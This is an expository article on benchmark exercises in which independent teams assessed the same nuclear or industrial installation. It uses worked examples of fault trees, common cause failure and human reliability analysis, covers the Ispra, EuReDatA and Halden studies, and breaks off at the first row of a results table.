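# How far independent teams disagree when they assess the same risk: benchmark exercises in nuclear and industrial risk assessment

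## How a risk assessment produces a number, and what a benchmark exercise tests

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often a complex installation, such as a nuclear reactor or a chemical store, will suffer a serious accident. They list the chains of failures that could end in the accident, work out how often each should occur, and add up the results. Much of Europe calls the method probabilistic safety assessment, and the chemical industry calls it quantitative risk assessment. In a benchmark exercise, several teams independently assess one installation (the reference plant) from the same documents. The organisers then compare the answers, which have often differed by factors of ten to ten thousand, and look for the causes of the differences.

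The framework for reactors goes back to a 1967 paper by the British safety engineer F. R. Farmer, who wanted engineers to estimate the likelihoods of a wide range of accidents instead of sorting accidents into credible and incredible ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, carried out the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that the study surprisingly found that a small pipe break, human error, or a single cause that disabled several backup components at once could matter more to risk than the large pipe break designers had planned for. PRA results have since informed decisions, including the NRC's 1985 decision to let the Indian Point plants in New York State keep running.

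### From initiating event to core damage frequency

A reactor PRA starts from the outcome analysts want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the core. NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps that follow. The analysts list the initiating events, which are disturbances that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe or the loss of power from the grid. They give each event a frequency, the average number of times it occurs per year. Siu and colleagues use 0.05 per year as their example for loss of grid power, which is one loss every 20 years on average, though two could occur in the same month.

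For each initiating event, the analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that branches on whether each safety function works. After a loss of grid power, for example, the tree branches first on whether the emergency diesel generators start. If they start, the next branch is whether the pumps deliver cooling water, and if the pumps fail, the next is whether the operators find another source in time. Every path through the tree is an accident sequence. Some end in a safe recovery and others in core damage.

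Each branch needs a probability, which for equipment usually comes from a fault tree, a logic diagram that breaks a system's failure down into failures of its parts. The tree combines these failures mainly through AND gates and OR gates. An AND gate represents a failure that occurs only if every input fails, so the analyst multiplies the input probabilities, provided that the inputs are independent. At an OR gate, one failed input is enough, and adding the probabilities gives a good approximation when they are small.

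*Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2014) illustrates this with a computer that has one data bus, one power supply, two processors and three memory units. The computer still works if one processor and one memory unit fail. An analyst can use the fault tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that make the system fail. Here they are the bus alone, the power supply alone, both processors, and any two memory units. The list shows that the second processor doesn't help if the shared power supply fails, which a count of the parts would not show.

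The cut sets also give a quick estimate of the probability of failure. If each memory unit fails with probability 0.1, each pair fails with probability 0.01, and the three possible pairs add up to 0.03. The exact figure is 0.028, because the sum counts the case of three failed units more than once. Analysts call this the rare event approximation, and it becomes more accurate as failures get rarer.

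The probabilities at the bottom of the tree come from component data. Analysts typically count failures over many demands or hours of running and pool the counts across similar components. Counting failures takes judgment. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, note that maintenance records often leave it unclear whether a fault would have stopped the component from doing its job in an accident. Analysts also estimate human error probabilities, the chances that operators fail a defined task, from factors such as training, procedures and the conditions the operators would face.

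In the last step, the analyst takes every sequence that ends in core damage, multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of the failures that follow it, and adds up the results. NRC explains that this total is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. A PRA that stops there is a Level 1 study. A Level 2 study also covers the release of radioactive material, and a Level 3 study adds health effects and economic losses. Siu and colleagues collected core damage frequencies for 61 American reactor units and found values from about 4×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a median of about 5×10⁻⁵, or one accident in 20,000 years of operation.

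### Four pumps and one assumption

A cooling system with four identical pumps, any one of which can do the whole job, illustrates how much a single modelling choice can matter. If each pump fails to start once in 100 demands (an illustrative figure) and the four failures are independent, the system fails with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million.

Real pumps share a designer, a maintenance crew, a room and perhaps a batch of bad bearings. Any of these can produce a common cause failure, in which one shared cause takes out several redundant components. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta factor, the assumed share of a component's failures that also take out its redundant partners. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its own analysts, gives the formula as a split of the total failure probability Q of one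 component into an independent part and a common part:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

For four pumps of which one is enough, the system fails if all four fail independently or if the common cause strikes:

P(system fails) ≈ [(1 − β)Q]⁴ + βQ

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.009⁴, or about 7×10⁻⁹, and the second is 0.001. The total is about 10⁻³, 100,000 times the answer under independence. The common cause term is so much larger than the other that adding a fifth pump of the same kind would make almost no difference.

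This difference affects the final total. Suppose the plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, and the core is damaged whenever all four pumps then fail. If the pumps fail independently, this sequence contributes 5×10⁻¹⁰ per year, and an analyst would drop it as negligible. With the beta factor, it contributes 5×10⁻⁵ per year, as much as the median American plant's entire core damage frequency.

The beta factor is crude because it allows only for one pump failing alone or all of them failing together. Most plant owners' PRAs have replaced it with the Multiple Greek Letter model, which adds parameters for partial failures of the group. For three pumps, the added parameter is γ, the chance that a cause that has already disabled two pumps also disables the third. With the same Q and β and a γ of 0.5, the NRC's formula gives a probability of about 5×10⁻⁴ that all three pumps fail, half of what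 the beta factor gives. That difference is much smaller than the effect of leaving out common cause failures altogether, which would change the answer by a factor of a thousand.

Analysts must also decide which components belong in the same common cause group. Under the American PRA standard, they are to consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. But according to the NRC handbook, no guidance exists on how to weigh these factors. The NRC based the groups in its own plant models on the developers' "experience and expectation" and on the plant owners' PRAs. Software cannot make this decision either. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga, experts have to look for the causes because these lie outside the fault tree, and the process is "quite informal".

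### Kinds of uncertainty

If an engineer tests one pump 100 times, and then another 100 times, the number of failures will probably differ between the two runs even if nothing about the pump has changed. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains even when the failure rate is known. Nobody knows the exact failure rate, even after the tests, and this lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty. Siu and colleagues, who use the pump example, add that the line between the two is partly the modeller's choice.

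A PRA expresses aleatory uncertainty in its basic output, a frequency. Disagreement between teams is mostly about epistemic uncertainty, which Drouin and colleagues divide into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the input values, such as whether the pump fails once in 100 demands or once in 50, or whether β is 0.05 or 0.2. Model uncertainty arises where several modelling approaches exist and none is clearly more correct than the others. Drouin and colleagues' examples include the treatment of common cause failure and the method for quantifying operator errors. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the model leaves out. This includes failures nobody has thought of as well as deliberate omissions, as when a plant has no earthquake analysis or when analysts skip the effects of ageing and poor organisation because there is no agreed method for modelling them.

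Everett and Dezfuli (2018) argue in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that gaps of this last type make PRAs systematically underestimate accident probabilities, because the sum includes only known causes. For a new system, they add, the known causes may be a small fraction of the total.

Teams usually report a range around their estimate, but that range can cover less of the uncertainty than it appears to. Siu and colleagues looked at past full-scope reactor PRAs and found that the top of the range (the 95th percentile) was typically about ten or more times the bottom (the 5th). These ranges generally reflected parameter uncertainty alone. In the four-pump example, if each pump's failure rate could be up to three times higher or lower, the result assuming independence would range from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 8×10⁻⁷. Even the upper end is less than a thousandth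 of the result with common cause failure included.

### Why accident records cannot settle the matter

The most direct way to check an estimated frequency is to count accidents over time. At 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, a single plant would have to run for 20,000 years to produce one core damage accident on average. Pooling data from many plants shortens the wait, but not by enough. Siu and colleagues count one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years of American light water reactor operation. From this they derive a frequency of about 3×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 90 per cent range from 1×10⁻⁵ to 8×10⁻⁴. The central figure is six times the median PRA estimate, but the accident record does not refute that estimate, which also lies well inside the range.

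Worldwide records contain more accidents but raise other problems. Published estimates after the 2011 Fukushima accident ranged from about 1×10⁻⁴ to 2×10⁻³ per reactor-year, partly because accidents were counted differently. One estimate was based on eleven accidents, including some at early and experimental reactors, while another was based on three, with the Fukushima meltdowns counted as a single event. Pooling worldwide records also treats a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl and a modern American plant as interchangeable, and ignores decades of safety improvements. Siu and colleagues, who wrote for a regulator that relies on PRA, have some interest in making this objection, but it is sound. They also concede that modellers should re-examine their habits if the records and the models differ widely.

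Parts of a PRA are easier to check. Pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to compare their assumed failure rates with experience, and the NRC's comparisons have found general agreement. The agency also compared PRA estimates with operating records for five types of safety system. It found reasonable agreement for four and had too little data to judge the fifth. The way analysts put the parts together remains largely untested: which sequences they include, which failures they treat as independent, and what they assume operators would do in a situation no crew has faced.

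Comparing teams' results is one of the few ways to test such estimates. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, since teams that agree may all share a mistake. If the highest estimate is R times the lowest, at least one of the two must be wrong by a factor of √R or more, whatever the true value is. When two estimates are a hundredfold apart, for example, at least one is off by a factor of ten or more. This holds only if both teams were answering the same question about the same plant, and much of the design of a benchmark exercise is meant to ensure that they are.

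### How organisers run an exercise

A benchmark exercise usually begins by giving every team the same documents. In the ASSURANCE project, a European exercise in which seven teams analysed one ammonia store between 1998 and 2001, the organisers compiled the plant documentation, arranged one site visit and circulated the answers to the teams' questions to everyone. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams also adopted common assumptions and some fictitious data to fill the gaps. The teams then worked separately, first listing the hazards and then putting numbers on them. The organisers compared the reports and discussed the differences with the teams at workshops.

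Comparing final numbers shows that teams disagree but not why, because one number may depend on a dozen separate choices. ASSURANCE dealt with this through case studies that broke the calculation into small parts. In the exercises that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran at Ispra, Italy, in the 1980s, the organisers held repeat rounds in which they fixed more of the assumptions and asked the teams to calculate again.

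Suppose every team assessing the four pumps accepts a failure rate of 0.01 per pump. In an open first round, some teams assume independence and answer 10⁻⁸, while others apply beta factors of up to 0.2 and answer as much as 2×10⁻³, so the answers span a factor of 200,000. In the second round, the organisers require everyone to use a beta factor but leave its value free. If the teams choose values between 0.05 and 0.2, their answers span a factor of four. In a third round with β fixed at 0.1, every team gets 10⁻³. The organisers have learned that nearly all of the original disagreement came from whether teams modelled common cause failure, and very little from their choice of β. They still don't know whether 0.1 is the right value, because fixing an assumption removes disagreement about it whether or not the assumption is true.

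Some of the differences found in benchmark exercises don't fit well into the standard types of uncertainty. For example, two analysts can run the same computer code on the same problem and get different results. Lauridsen and colleagues use the term operational uncertainty for variation that comes from analysts' choices, judgement and constraints.

### Measuring the spread

The simplest measure of how far teams disagree is the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest. However, this ratio depends only on the two most extreme estimates and tends to grow as more teams take part.

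The standard deviation of the logarithm uses every answer. Because the estimates range over powers of ten, analysts take the base-10 logarithm of each and compute the standard deviation of the results, so a value of 1 corresponds to a factor of ten. Suppose five teams answer 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ in one exercise, and five teams answer 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴ in another. The highest-to-lowest ratio is 100 in both, but the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.71 in the first and 1.0 in the second, because more teams in the second gave the highest or lowest answer.

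PRA analysts more often quote an error factor, which describes the spread of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). It is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, which equals the ratio of the median to the 5th percentile. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the 5th percentile is 10⁻⁶, the median is 10⁻⁵ and the 95th percentile is 10⁻⁴, so the error factor is 10. The mean of that distribution is 2.7×10⁻⁵, nearly three times the median, because the distribution has a long upper tail. Two teams with identical views can therefore seem to disagree if one reports a mean and the other a median. An error factor of 10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.61 in base-10 logarithms (the logarithm of the error factor divided by 1.645).

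The conversion also shows that the simple ratio grows with the number of teams, so a ratio from a two-team comparison can't be compared directly with one from a ten-team exercise. If teams' answers scattered at random with an error factor of 10, two teams would typically differ by a factor of about 5, while the highest and lowest of ten teams would typically differ by a factor of about 75.

An error factor can describe either the scatter between teams' estimates or the within-team interval, which is the range one team states around its own estimate. If teams judged their own uncertainty well, the two should be similar in size. Lauridsen and colleagues recall that in an early European exercise on system reliability, the ranges that single teams stated were significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates.

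## Four Ispra exercises on reactor safety systems and component data

The exercise in which teams stated such narrow ranges was the first in a series that the Joint Research Centre (JRC) coordinated from Ispra in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four exercises, on systems reliability, common cause failure, human reliability and event sequences. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). The JRC also organised an exercise on component failure data for EuReDatA, an association of organisations that ran reliability data banks.

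### Why the Commission wanted comparable assessments

PRA had spread quickly after the American Reactor Safety Study. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noted that the method's acronyms had become "part of the everyday jargon" of nuclear safety. Governments sponsored some of the studies, but industry carried out many others alone or in joint ventures. According to the Joint Research Centre's *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988), analysts used a variety of approaches and presented their results in forms "very difficult to compare". Some countries, including the Netherlands, were by then basing the acceptance of new hazardous plants on calculated risk, so the choice of analyst could affect whether a plant got its permit.

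According to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1985), a primary aim of the JRC's work on reliability and risk was to make PRA methods "more easily interchangeable" and to establish harmonised procedures. The *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) gives the aims of the series as assessing the state of the art, assessing the uncertainties and eventually arriving at consensus procedures. The last two are in some tension, because an organiser who wants to find out how far analysts disagree has to let them work as they normally would, whereas a consensus procedure limits what they may choose.

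The JRC already had experience with similar comparisons, but in most of them someone could check the answers directly, which is not possible in a PRA exercise. In 1987 six clinical laboratories tested blood serum samples whose lithium content the JRC had already determined. The JRC's reactor safety programme also included PISC, in which inspection teams searched the same steel components for flaws with ultrasound and other methods. Investigators could cut the steel open afterwards and see what the inspectors had missed. The Joint Research Centre's *Annual Report* (1988) notes that bodies responsible for engineering codes were already putting PISC results into practice.

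The teams in the reactor exercises came from industry, research institutes and safety authorities. The JRC, which had a stake in the series, considered it highly successful and said it had given these groups a common language.

### Systems reliability: one system, several fault trees

The first exercise dealt with the reliability of a single system. The Joint Research Centre remarked that the comparison produced "some very interesting lessons", even though engineers had assumed that fault tree analysis was well established. It later concluded from this exercise and the one on common cause failure that different assumptions, subjective judgement and implicit procedures in modelling had contributed significantly to the spread of results and made the analyses hard to compare.

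The four pumps from the earlier example show how much an unstated assumption can change a result. If they fail independently and one pump can deliver enough water, the probability of system failure is 10⁻⁸, as before. If the plant needs two pumps, the system fails when any three fail, and the probability rises to about 4×10⁻⁶, or 400 times as much. Two analysts who make different assumptions about how many pumps the plant needs may both draw a correct fault tree for the system they have in mind. Someone who compares only their final numbers might well attribute the difference to the failure data.

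Analysts also divide systems into parts in different ways. One team may treat a pump and its motor as a single component while another models them separately. The results should be similar if the teams adapt their data to match, but Lauridsen and colleagues warn that the choice can bias the result in practice. Suppose the failure probability of 0.01 per pump already includes 0.004 for motor faults. A team that takes 0.01 from a data bank and then adds the motor separately counts motor faults twice and gets 0.014. For four independent pumps, this makes the probability of losing all of them almost four times as high.

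Some procedures are hidden in the software, such as how it handles a large fault tree with more minimal cut sets than it can store. SALP-PC, the JRC's program for personal computers, stored at most 4,000 and could discard any whose probability fell below a threshold. If a tree has 10,000 cut sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each, a threshold of 10⁻⁸ removes them all, along with a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵. The JRC considered a cut-off "of little value" unless the analyst also knows roughly how much probability it has removed, and built an estimate of this into the program. Two teams with identical trees and data could still report different results if they set different thresholds and ignored the probability removed.

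In a 1986 paper on uncertainties in systems reliability modelling, Aniello Amendola of the JRC reported that the teams' stated error ranges were significantly narrower than the scatter of their point values. Lauridsen and colleagues, who include Amendola, cite this finding when they discuss a fairly harmless explanation for disagreement, that teams might agree on the range of plausible values for a component's failure probability but pick different points within it. If that were the only cause, the stated ranges should have been about as wide as the scatter, so the teams must also have disagreed about things that their ranges didn't cover.

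The two analysts who disagree about how many pumps the plant needs would have the same problem. If both let a pump's failure probability vary from half to twice the assumed 0.01, the one who thinks one pump is enough reports a range from 6×10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6×10⁻⁷, and the other reports 5×10⁻⁷ to 3×10⁻⁵. The ranges don't overlap, although each spans a factor of 60 or more.

### Common cause failure at Grohnde

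In the second exercise, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of Grohnde, a pressurised water reactor in West Germany. In this type of reactor, the water that cools the core transfers its heat to a separate water circuit in the steam generators. The auxiliary feedwater system supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply is lost, so they can keep removing heat.

The organisers defined a common set of problems, and the teams had to identify the dependent failures, model them and quantify them. Large differences can arise before anyone chooses a number. Suppose two of the four pumps in the example have electric motors and the other two have diesel engines. An analyst who puts all four in one common cause group and uses a beta factor of 0.1 gets a probability of about 10⁻³ that all four fail, as before. An analyst who decides the two types have nothing important in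 common forms two groups of two. With the same beta factor, each pair fails with a probability of about 1.1×10⁻³, and both pairs fail together with a probability of about 1.2×10⁻⁶. The results differ by a factor of more than 800 although the analysts agree on the pump data, the model and the value of beta.

Kraftwerk Union (KWU), which had built the Grohnde reactor, took part under a West German government contract. According to its final report, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), the right method depends on the purpose of the analysis and on the quality and extent of the data. These factors may also determine how detailed the analysis needs to be. This makes a consensus procedure harder to write, because teams with different data could have good reasons for using different methods.

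The KWU report also warns of two types of error that analysts can make when they apply data from systems with one degree of redundancy to a system with a different degree. Both lead to extremely pessimistic results. Analysts can hardly avoid such transfers, because multiple failures are so rare that one plant's records contain few or none, and the other plants that could supply data often have a different number of redundant pumps.

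Two made-up cases, which are not KWU's own, show how a transfer can go wrong in either direction. In the first, an analyst has records from plants with two pumps. They show that when one pump fails, the other fails from the same cause 10 per cent of the time. The analyst uses this figure as the beta factor for a plant with four pumps and gets 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³, for the loss of all four. But a cause that disables two pumps won't always disable the third and the fourth. If it spreads to each further pump only one time in five, the correct result is:

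0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4×10⁻⁵

The analyst's figure is 25 times too high.

In the second case, the records come from plants with four pumps, and the plant under study has two. The records show that exactly two pumps fail together once in 1,000 demands. An analyst who takes 10⁻³ as the probability of losing both pumps at the new plant has overlooked that four pumps form six different pairs. If every pair is equally exposed, only a sixth of the recorded events would have hit any given pair. These events therefore justify a probability of about 1.7×10⁻⁴. (Events that disabled three or four pumps would add to this, and the analyst would have to count them separately.)

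In both cases the analyst uses real data and a standard model and does the arithmetic correctly, so a second team could repeat the calculation without noticing the mistake. To find it, the team would have to ask where the data came from and how many pumps those plants had. Unlike uncertainty about β, mistakes like these can be corrected once an expert spots them.

### Event sequences: putting the parts together

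In 1987 the Commission engaged thirteen organisations from Italy, Britain, France, West Germany, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands for an exercise on event sequences. The Commission and the national laboratories shared the costs. According to the Joint Research Centre, the exercise was meant to compare different aspects of PRA methods and help harmonise them.

According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, one participant, the West German reactor safety organisation GRS, proposed to analyse a complete event sequence diagram with fault trees for a European pressurised water reactor. GRS considered this the only way to describe the dependencies of the whole system correctly.

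An analyst who studies two safety systems separately can easily miss what they share. Suppose each system fails with a probability of 10⁻³, and half of that comes from an electrical supply that serves both. Someone who multiplies the two results gets 10⁻⁶ for the loss of both systems. But the shared supply alone fails with a probability of 5×10⁻⁴ and disables both, so the true figure is about 500 times higher. Each study can be correct on its own, and the error arises only when someone combines them, so an exercise limited to one system would never reveal it.

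Britain's Safety and Reliability Directorate (SRD) planned to analyse the selected sequence with its usual event trees and fault trees, along with techniques from the exercises on common cause failure and human factors. In its CORDIS entry, it said it would report on whether current technology was adequate. There was reason to question this because an event sequence usually needs methods for human reliability as well as for system reliability and common cause failure, and the Joint Research Centre had just found the human reliability methods less complete and accurate than the others.

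Combining several uncertain quantities also widens the spread between teams. Suppose a sequence frequency is the product of an initiating event frequency, a system failure probability and a human error probability, and the teams' estimates of each have a standard deviation of 0.5 in base-10 logarithms, or an error factor of about 7. If each team's estimate of one quantity is unrelated to its estimates of the others, the standard deviation of the product is √3 × 0.5, or about 0.87, and the error factor is about 27. If some teams are cautious about everything and others are optimistic about everything, the standard deviations add up to 1.5, and the error factor is nearly 300. Moderate disagreement at every step can therefore produce very large disagreement about the sequence frequency, even if no team has made an identifiable mistake.

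The participants did not all describe the goal the same way. GRS wanted to derive "consensus procedures" with the other Europeans and did not intend to develop new ones. The ultimate aim in SRD's entry was to identify "optimum procedures" for analysts. A group can agree on a procedure simply because it is familiar or cheap, but calling it optimum requires some evidence about accuracy.

### The same failure records in different hands

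In the reactor exercises, teams could disagree about the plant, the model and the data at once. The EuReDatA exercise examined only how organisations turn a collection of failure reports into a failure rate.

EuReDatA operated under a 1985 agreement between the European Atomic Energy Community and thirty other bodies, among them the French utility EDF, BP, Volvo and the European Space Agency. It aimed to promote the exchange of reliability data, encourage compatible definitions and set up agreed methods for validating data. In April 1987 its members asked the JRC to organise a benchmark exercise. Besi and Colombo (1989), in *Report on the On-Going EUREDATA Benchmark Exercise on Data Analysis*, say the main aim was to compare the methods organisations used to estimate reliability parameters and functions from field data. The raw records came from the Component Event Data Bank, where the JRC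 collected information on how components behaved in nuclear power plants in several European countries.

Since everyone started from the same records, the organisations could disagree only because they read the records differently or applied different statistics. Both can vary widely. For example, if records show eight faults in 20 pumps that each ran for 10,000 hours, an analyst who counts all eight faults over 200,000 running hours gets a failure rate of 4×10⁻⁵ per hour. Another excludes four of the faults as small leaks that would not have stopped a pump in an emergency, and gets 2×10⁻⁵. A third also excludes the leaks but divides by calendar time. If the pumps ran for only a tenth of the time they were installed, the result is 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, a twentieth of the first figure.

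Some of this disagreement is only apparent. A rate per running hour and a rate per calendar hour measure different things, and either can be right if the analyst uses it consistently. Mistakes arise when someone takes a number from a data bank without checking which kind of hour it refers to. EuReDatA's work on compatible definitions could prevent this sort of confusion. The decision about the leaks is harder to standardise because maintenance records are often unclear on this point.

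The organisations also had to estimate "functions", which can describe how a failure rate changes with age. Suppose that six of the eight faults occurred in the first 2,000 running hours of a pump's life and only two in the following 8,000. The rate is 1.5×10⁻⁴ per hour for new pumps and about 1.3×10⁻⁵ for older ones. An analyst who assumes a constant rate gets 4×10⁻⁵, nearly four times too low for new pumps and about three times too high for older ones.

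The choice of statistical method matters most when failures are rare. If a valve has worked 10,000 times without failing, dividing failures by demands gives a failure probability of zero, which no careful analyst would put into a fault tree. A common Bayesian formula in effect adds half a failure to the count and gives about 5×10⁻⁵. An analyst who wants a cautious value may prefer the upper 95 per cent confidence limit, which is about 3×10⁻⁴. The last two figures differ by a factor of six, although both come from a correct reading of the same record.

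The exercise was still under way when Besi and Colombo described it in 1989. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Annual Report 92* (1993), the data bank had since stopped operating as a centralised system, and the JRC had reordered the data and built an improved version for personal computers.

### Software as a remedy

The Joint Research Centre's main technical response to the differences between analysts was a software project called STARS. Analysts still built fault trees largely by hand, and the Centre wanted computer assistance partly to save effort and partly to "reduce the analyst to analyst variability". It also wanted studies to be easier for outsiders to examine, because licensing authorities were starting to use probabilistic methods.

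STARS was an expert system, a program that applies rules gathered from specialists. The user would describe the plant, and the program would use stored knowledge about types of equipment, processes and substances to work out which faults could lead to a hazard, then help construct the fault tree. Two teams that described the plant in the same way should have produced much the same tree, and a reviewer could have inspected the rules behind it. But a mistake in those rules would have affected both teams' trees. In 1987 the developers had a fault tree module but were still only planning to consider common cause failure, the subject of one of the JRC's exercises.

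The JRC developed the system with Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and formally closed the project at the end of 1992. By then the toolkit included an expert system for building fault trees, an editor for changing them and a module for finding their cut sets.

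## Predicting operator error: the Ispra human factors exercise and the simulator studies

Analysts can count how often pumps and valves fail, but they have much less data on operator errors, because most crews never face the accidents in a PRA. They use human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate the probabilities of these errors. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra count about fifty HRA methods worldwide.

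Most teams in the Ispra human factors exercise relied on a few of these methods. With THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), the analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each in published tables, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. With SLIM (Success Likelihood Index Methodology), judges rate how favourable the conditions are, and the analyst converts the ratings into probabilities by comparison with tasks whose error rates are already available. HCR (Human Cognitive Reliability) is a formula for the chance that a crew has not responded when its time runs out.

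### Three rounds at Ispra

The fifteen teams analysed work on the feedwater systems of a German pressurised water reactor. Poucet describes two study cases. In the first, on routine tests and maintenance, the teams estimated the chances that a test would cause a failure, that an existing failure would go unnoticed, and that a mistake during the test would disturb the running plant. The second dealt with an emergency in which the operators had to diagnose and correct a malfunction.

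*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes the rounds in detail. Every team received the same plant description, written procedures, details of the staff's training, and a video of the control panels and the tasks. The organisers also circulated the answers to all questions.

In the first round of the maintenance case, each team used its own methods and data and chose which mistakes to analyse. The teams also divided the work into different steps and concentrated on different parts of it. Boring and colleagues conclude that this made it virtually impossible to compare either teams or methods. A ratio of highest to lowest estimate would have meant little, since the estimates referred to different mistakes.

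For the second round, the organisers picked two failures: staff not noticing a faulty check valve, and staff leaving venting valves open after the test. They also removed differences in the teams' background assumptions and told every team to use THERP and SLIM. The estimates still varied widely. The teams interpreted the failures differently, disagreed about which actions were necessary, and made different allowances for recovery, the chance that someone notices a mistake and corrects it in time.

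They also broke the tasks down to different depths. Boring and Joe (2014), in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*, report that teams that used finer steps got lower probabilities, some of them unrealistically low, because they hadn't properly accounted for the links between steps. Suppose a technician forgets to close a valve once in 100 tests, and two colleagues who check the work each miss an open valve one time in ten. An analyst who multiplies the three figures gets 10⁻⁴. But colleagues who trust the technician may not look very hard. THERP includes a formula for such cases. Under "high dependence", the chance that a check fails rises from N to (1 + N)/2, which here means from 0.1 to 0.55. The result is then:

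0.01 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 3×10⁻³

This is 30 times the figure for independent checks.

In the third round, the organisers narrowed the question to one precisely defined failure, in which staff don't detect that a side port of the check valve has stayed open. They supplied the complete model, but the teams still had to choose the numbers to put into it. In the earlier example with four pumps, the organisers had fixed the inputs as well as the model, and all disagreement vanished. The spread at Ispra was smaller than in the second round but still considerable, because the teams took their numbers from different THERP tables or from different rows of the same table. Boring and colleagues note that even without modelling differences, the estimates were in many cases several orders of magnitude apart.

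The choice of method explains only part of this. Analysts who used the same method also differed considerably, though least with THERP. THERP and SLIM gave broadly similar results, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because some teams had used THERP values to calibrate SLIM. There is no record of how well each team knew SLIM, so some of the scatter may come from inexperience with it.

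The emergency case began with a loss of grid power that shut down the reactor. Unless the operators acted, the water in the steam generators would fall to a critical level within 40 minutes. The organisers let the teams model this as they liked. Many added HCR because the operators had to diagnose the problem under time pressure. The teams again divided the task differently and reached considerably different probabilities. The HCR results varied more than the THERP results.

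A PRA usually defines a human failure by its effect on the plant, such as a failure to start emergency cooling, and doesn't list the tasks that this covers. Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events*, suspect that such loose definitions were still a significant source of disagreement thirty years after Ispra, where the problem took three rounds to control.

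### Early comparisons with counted errors

The Ispra organisers had no data on how often real staff made these mistakes, so they could not tell which team was closest to the truth. Boring and colleagues describe two later studies in which researchers did have observed error rates.

Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated manufacturing process under twelve conditions and found an overall error rate of 0.029. SLIM gave 0.037, and THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024 depending on one adjustment, so all the estimates were within a factor of two. The judges did much worse at ranking the twelve conditions by difficulty, and their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the observed one, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the judges were not experts in HRA, and some of the "errors" may have been deliberate risks, since participants had a reason to delay maintenance and finish more parts.

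Kirwan recruited 30 experienced analysts, ten for each of three methods, and asked them to estimate error rates for 30 tasks. The recorded rates came almost entirely from plant records or simulators. On average, 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. This is better than the Ispra results might suggest, although two estimates within that range can still differ from each other by a factor of 100. The analysts were also poor judges of their own accuracy. The tasks were mostly maintenance work, so the results are little evidence of how well analysts can predict a control room crew's response to an accident.

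### Fourteen crews at Halden

The organisers of the International HRA Empirical Study tested such predictions on the Halden Reactor Project's research simulator in Norway, where fourteen crews of licensed operators took part in 2006. Thirteen teams from industry, regulators and research institutes produced fourteen analyses, because one team applied two methods. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) covers the design and the overall results.

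Each crew faced two kinds of accident, each in a standard and a more complex version. In a steam generator tube rupture, a tube breaks and reactor coolant leaks into the separate water circuit that carries heat away. The crew must find the damaged steam generator, isolate it, and then cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the complex version, a steam pipe broke at the same time and the crew lost the radiation readings that normally reveal a tube rupture.

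In a loss of feedwater, the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew can't restore it, they have to cool the core directly by "bleed and feed", which means opening relief valves on the reactor's cooling circuit and pumping in fresh water. Under the procedure, the crews were to start bleed and feed when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 per cent. In the complex version, two of the three gauges stuck above that level, so a crew that followed this instruction literally would never start.

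All parties in the study worked blind. The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance, the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessment group reviewed the predictions before seeing the results. For each task, the teams gave a probability of failure, named the factors that would help or hinder the crews, and described how they expected events to unfold.

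The table lists most of the tasks, with failure counts from *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016). The organisers used these counts to calculate a 90 per cent range for each true failure probability. "Too high" and "too low" mean above and below that range, except for the two pressure tasks, where the evidence is less clear-cut. Simulator problems limited the feedwater counts to ten crews.

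| Task | Crews that failed | How the predictions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Shut off a leaking relief valve when the indicator wrongly reads "closed" | 7 of 7 | High, but many too low |
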